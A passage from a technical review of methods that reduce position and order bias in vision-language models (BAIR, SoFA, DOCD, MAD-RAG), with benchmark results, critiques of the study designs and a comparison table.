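| SkySenseGPT-7B | NWPU | 68.90 | 65.74 | 66.18 | 66.31 | 44.7 → 44.0 | 24.8 → 23.6 |
| EarthDial | NWPU | 93.13 | 91.28 | 91.64 | 91.72 | 60.8 → 59.7 | 6.5 → 5.9 |

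BAIR beat ordinary retrieval in all six cases, but the gains for DeepSeek-VL, SkySenseGPT and EarthDial were smaller than the standard deviation of the results. BAIR's lead over MAD-RAG was below 0.3 points in four of the six cases.

In five cases the correction rate fell along with the degradation rate. BAIR seems mainly to make the model rely less on the text, which preserves some right answers but loses some corrections. The exception is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where BAIR nearly doubled the correction rate and raised accuracy well above the level without text. Restoring visual attention to its level without text can't easily explain why the model corrected answers it had got wrong in that condition, and the gender-neutral text gave no help with the pronouns. BAIR may have made visual attention stronger than it was without text. Applying BAIR without any retrieved text would show whether it helps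 for reasons unrelated to retrieval.

On NWPU, SkySenseGPT scored 66.31% with BAIR, below the 68.90% it scored with no text. Instructing it to trust the image over the text gave a slightly better result than BAIR, at 66.59%. With LongLLMLingua, which removes some of the text, it scored 69.97%, and combining LongLLMLingua with BAIR raised this to 70.79%. Most of the retrieved paragraphs were distractors, so removing text probably helped more than reducing the model's attention to it.

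Jung and Wang also found that BAIR shifted attention from the last X-ray report towards the patient's own, as intended. This doesn't show that the answers depend less on position, because the researchers didn't move the patient's report to other places in the list.

### Tests with several images, and SoFA

To study position bias among images, Tian et al. shuffled the images in questions whose answers shouldn't depend on image order, then compared each model's best and worst runs. Close to 30% of predictions differed between the two runs in most of the open models, and about 25% differed in GPT-4o.

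The researchers devised a task called Position-wise Question Answering to see which positions caused trouble. The model receives 5 to 20 images and one question, such as how many cats are in each, and lists one answer per image. They used VQAv2 to build 1,000 examples for each number of images, then added four shuffled copies of each example.

The three open models (OpenFlamingo, Idefics2 and LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave) did best on the last images. With ten images, OpenFlamingo's accuracy was 51.8% on the first image and 59.7% on the last. With twenty, it was 36.8% and 50.2%, and random guessing would score 34.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, higher on the first and last images than on those in the middle. Tian et al. describe this as a difference between open and proprietary models, but GPT-4o was the only proprietary model they tested.

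The task differs from retrieval because every image has its own answer and there are no distractors. The model answers in image order, so it has already answered the same question many times when it reaches the last image. Those earlier answers could help it with later images and account for part of the recency bias. Asking about one image at a time, by number, would remove this advantage.

Recency bias may not appear in newer open models either. *Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks* (2026) found that InternVL3.5-8B attended more to earlier images in prompts with two to six images, but the paper did not measure accuracy by position.

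Tian et al. trace the bias to the causal mask. They tried two replacements, one that let every image attend to every other and one that let each image attend only to itself. Both made accuracy more even across positions but lower overall, probably because the model had not been trained with these masks.

Their remedy, SoFA, blends the causal mask with the two-way mask:

mask = (1 − σ) × causal + σ × two-way.

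SoFA lets each image attend fully to earlier images and, with a weight of σ, to later ones. With σ = 0.5, a later image counts for half as much as it would under the two-way mask. SoFA changes attention only between images, and only in every second layer. The researchers chose σ for each task using 32 examples. The best value was 0.75 for comparing pairs of images and 0.25 for video, where frame order carries information.

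The researchers repeated the shuffling test on five open models and four benchmarks. SoFA reduced the share of predictions that differed between the best and worst runs from 21%–42% to 5%–17%. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.8 points in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. For Idefics2 on the BLINK benchmark, the worst run improved from 43.3% to 47.2%, while the best rose less, from 48.7% to 49.1%. SoFA therefore met the standard for a good remedy on these tasks.

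SoFA also helped with long lists of images, raising average accuracy in a test of long prompts from 82.2% to 83.9% with three images and from 49.2% to 55.1% with a hundred. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), a separate group, used SoFA as a baseline for their own method in *CAMA* and found smaller average gains of 0.4 to 1.4 points in four models. Their prompts contained eight worked examples with images, and they measured only accuracy.

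Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Attention Divergence*, object that SoFA gives the model a form of attention it was not trained with. They also question whether the bias arises in attention. They asked LLaVA-OneVision-8B to give the number of the image that matched a caption. With eight images, it chose the seventh 49% of the time and never chose the fourth. In a small sample where the fourth of several images was correct, its attention peaked on the fourth, but it answered "third".

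Attention was itself biased by position in these tests. Among four similar images, choosing the one with the most attention gave 42.4% accuracy, worse than the model's own 49.6%. After Xian and colleagues corrected for how much attention each position usually receives, the same approach scored 64.4%. Their full method, which uses the corrected attention to estimate and remove the bias in each answer, scored 71.1%. It also raised the share of captions for which the model chose the same image across five shuffles from 13.9% to 51.3%.

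Because the answer was a number, the model may have been biased toward certain numbers as well as certain positions, as models are toward certain letters in multiple-choice tests. The results still suggest that evening out attention may not remove all the bias, because some of it can enter between attention and the final answer.

### DOCD: combining two prompt orders

In *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Gan, Song and colleagues inserted images at eleven points in the prompt, from before all the text to after it. Four small open models did best with the images at either end and worst with them in the middle. But the researchers chose the insertion points by counting tokens, so an image in the middle could split a sentence or separate the question from its answer options, which may explain some of the drop.

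Comparing the two ends avoids this problem. Moving the images from the start to the end lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 62.4% to 45.8% on MMStar, a test of visual reasoning, and from 82.8% to 65.2% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams. But on MuirBench, whose questions involve several images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B did better with the images last (40.4% against 36.9%).

DOCD runs the same model on two versions of the prompt at once, one with the images first and one in the user's order. At each step, it takes the 16 most likely next tokens under the user's order and scores each one by

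(1 − β) × log P(token | user's order) + β × log P(token | images first).

DOCD adds the highest-scoring token to both versions and continues. The researchers set β to 0.5. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 under the user's order and 0.1 with the image first, while "blue" has 0.3 and 0.8. The scores are −1.41 for "grey" and −0.71 for "blue", so DOCD chooses "blue". Gan and colleagues call the method contrastive, but it averages the two predictions, whereas classic contrastive decoding subtracts one from the other.

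| Benchmark | Model | Images first | Images last | Images last, with DOCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.4% | 41.0% | 56.2% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.4% | 45.8% | 62.6% |
| | Idefics2 | 30.2% | 17.3% | 30.0% |
| MMBench | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 77.7% | 64.9% | 78.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.2% | 72.9% | 82.8% |
| | Idefics2 | 75.1% | 29.5% | 72.6% |

Across eight benchmarks, DOCD improved accuracy over the images-last prompt by an average of 9.7 points for the smaller Qwen model and 9.5 for the larger. The average gains over the images-first prompt were only 1.5 and 0.7 points. Since DOCD needs the images-first prompt too, a developer who controls the prompt could get most of the benefit from that prompt alone, with about half the decoding work.

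The results for images in the middle are unreliable. Every baseline figure in that table is identical to the one for images last, although the researchers' own position test found different accuracy for the two placements. They also give β = 1 as an example setting for this test. At that value, the user's order determines only which tokens are candidates, and the images-first prompt determines which one is chosen.

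Gan and colleagues also fine-tuned both Qwen models on examples that mixed images and text. When the images came last, accuracy changed by between −5.7 and +5.9 points, depending on the benchmark, and the average fell slightly for both models. They conclude that such training is not enough to remove the bias. But the lower averages may just mean that the fine-tuning was poor, so this trial can't support such a general conclusion.

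### Comparing the four methods

| | MAD-RAG | BAIR | SoFA | DOCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Attention outputs in every layer | Attention scores in every layer | Attention mask in every second layer | Next-token probabilities |
| Extra computation | 9% to 11% more time | 5% to 10% more time, including an extra pass without the text | No extra pass | A second stream of decoding |
| Tuning | One setting, 0.5 by default | One setting, chosen for each task | One setting, chosen for each task | Two settings, the same for all benchmarks |
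| Tested on retrieved items | Yes, text passages | Yes, text with the correct item always included | No | No |
| Outcome measured | Accuracy and recovered answers | Accuracy, correction and degradation rates, attention | Accuracy by position, changes after shuffling | Accuracy in each order |

The first three methods require open weights. DOCD could in principle run on a proprietary model whose provider reveals enough token probabilities. Repeating the question and putting the image first both work with any model.

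Only Tian et al. measured position bias directly, before and after applying their remedy. Gan et al. measured the gap between two orders, but DOCD closes it largely by drawing on the better order. The tests of MAD-RAG and BAIR show whether retrieved text does less harm, but not whether the model still favours the first passage or weighs text and images properly.

SoFA and DOCD, as designed, would also have no effect on the standard KB-VQA prompt. That prompt contains a single image, so there is no attention between images for SoFA to change, and the image already comes first, so DOCD's two prompts would be identical. DOCD could be adapted to average over two prompts, one with the passages in their original order and one with them reversed. A gold passage at either end of the list would then come first in one of the prompts, but one in the middle would stay in the middle.
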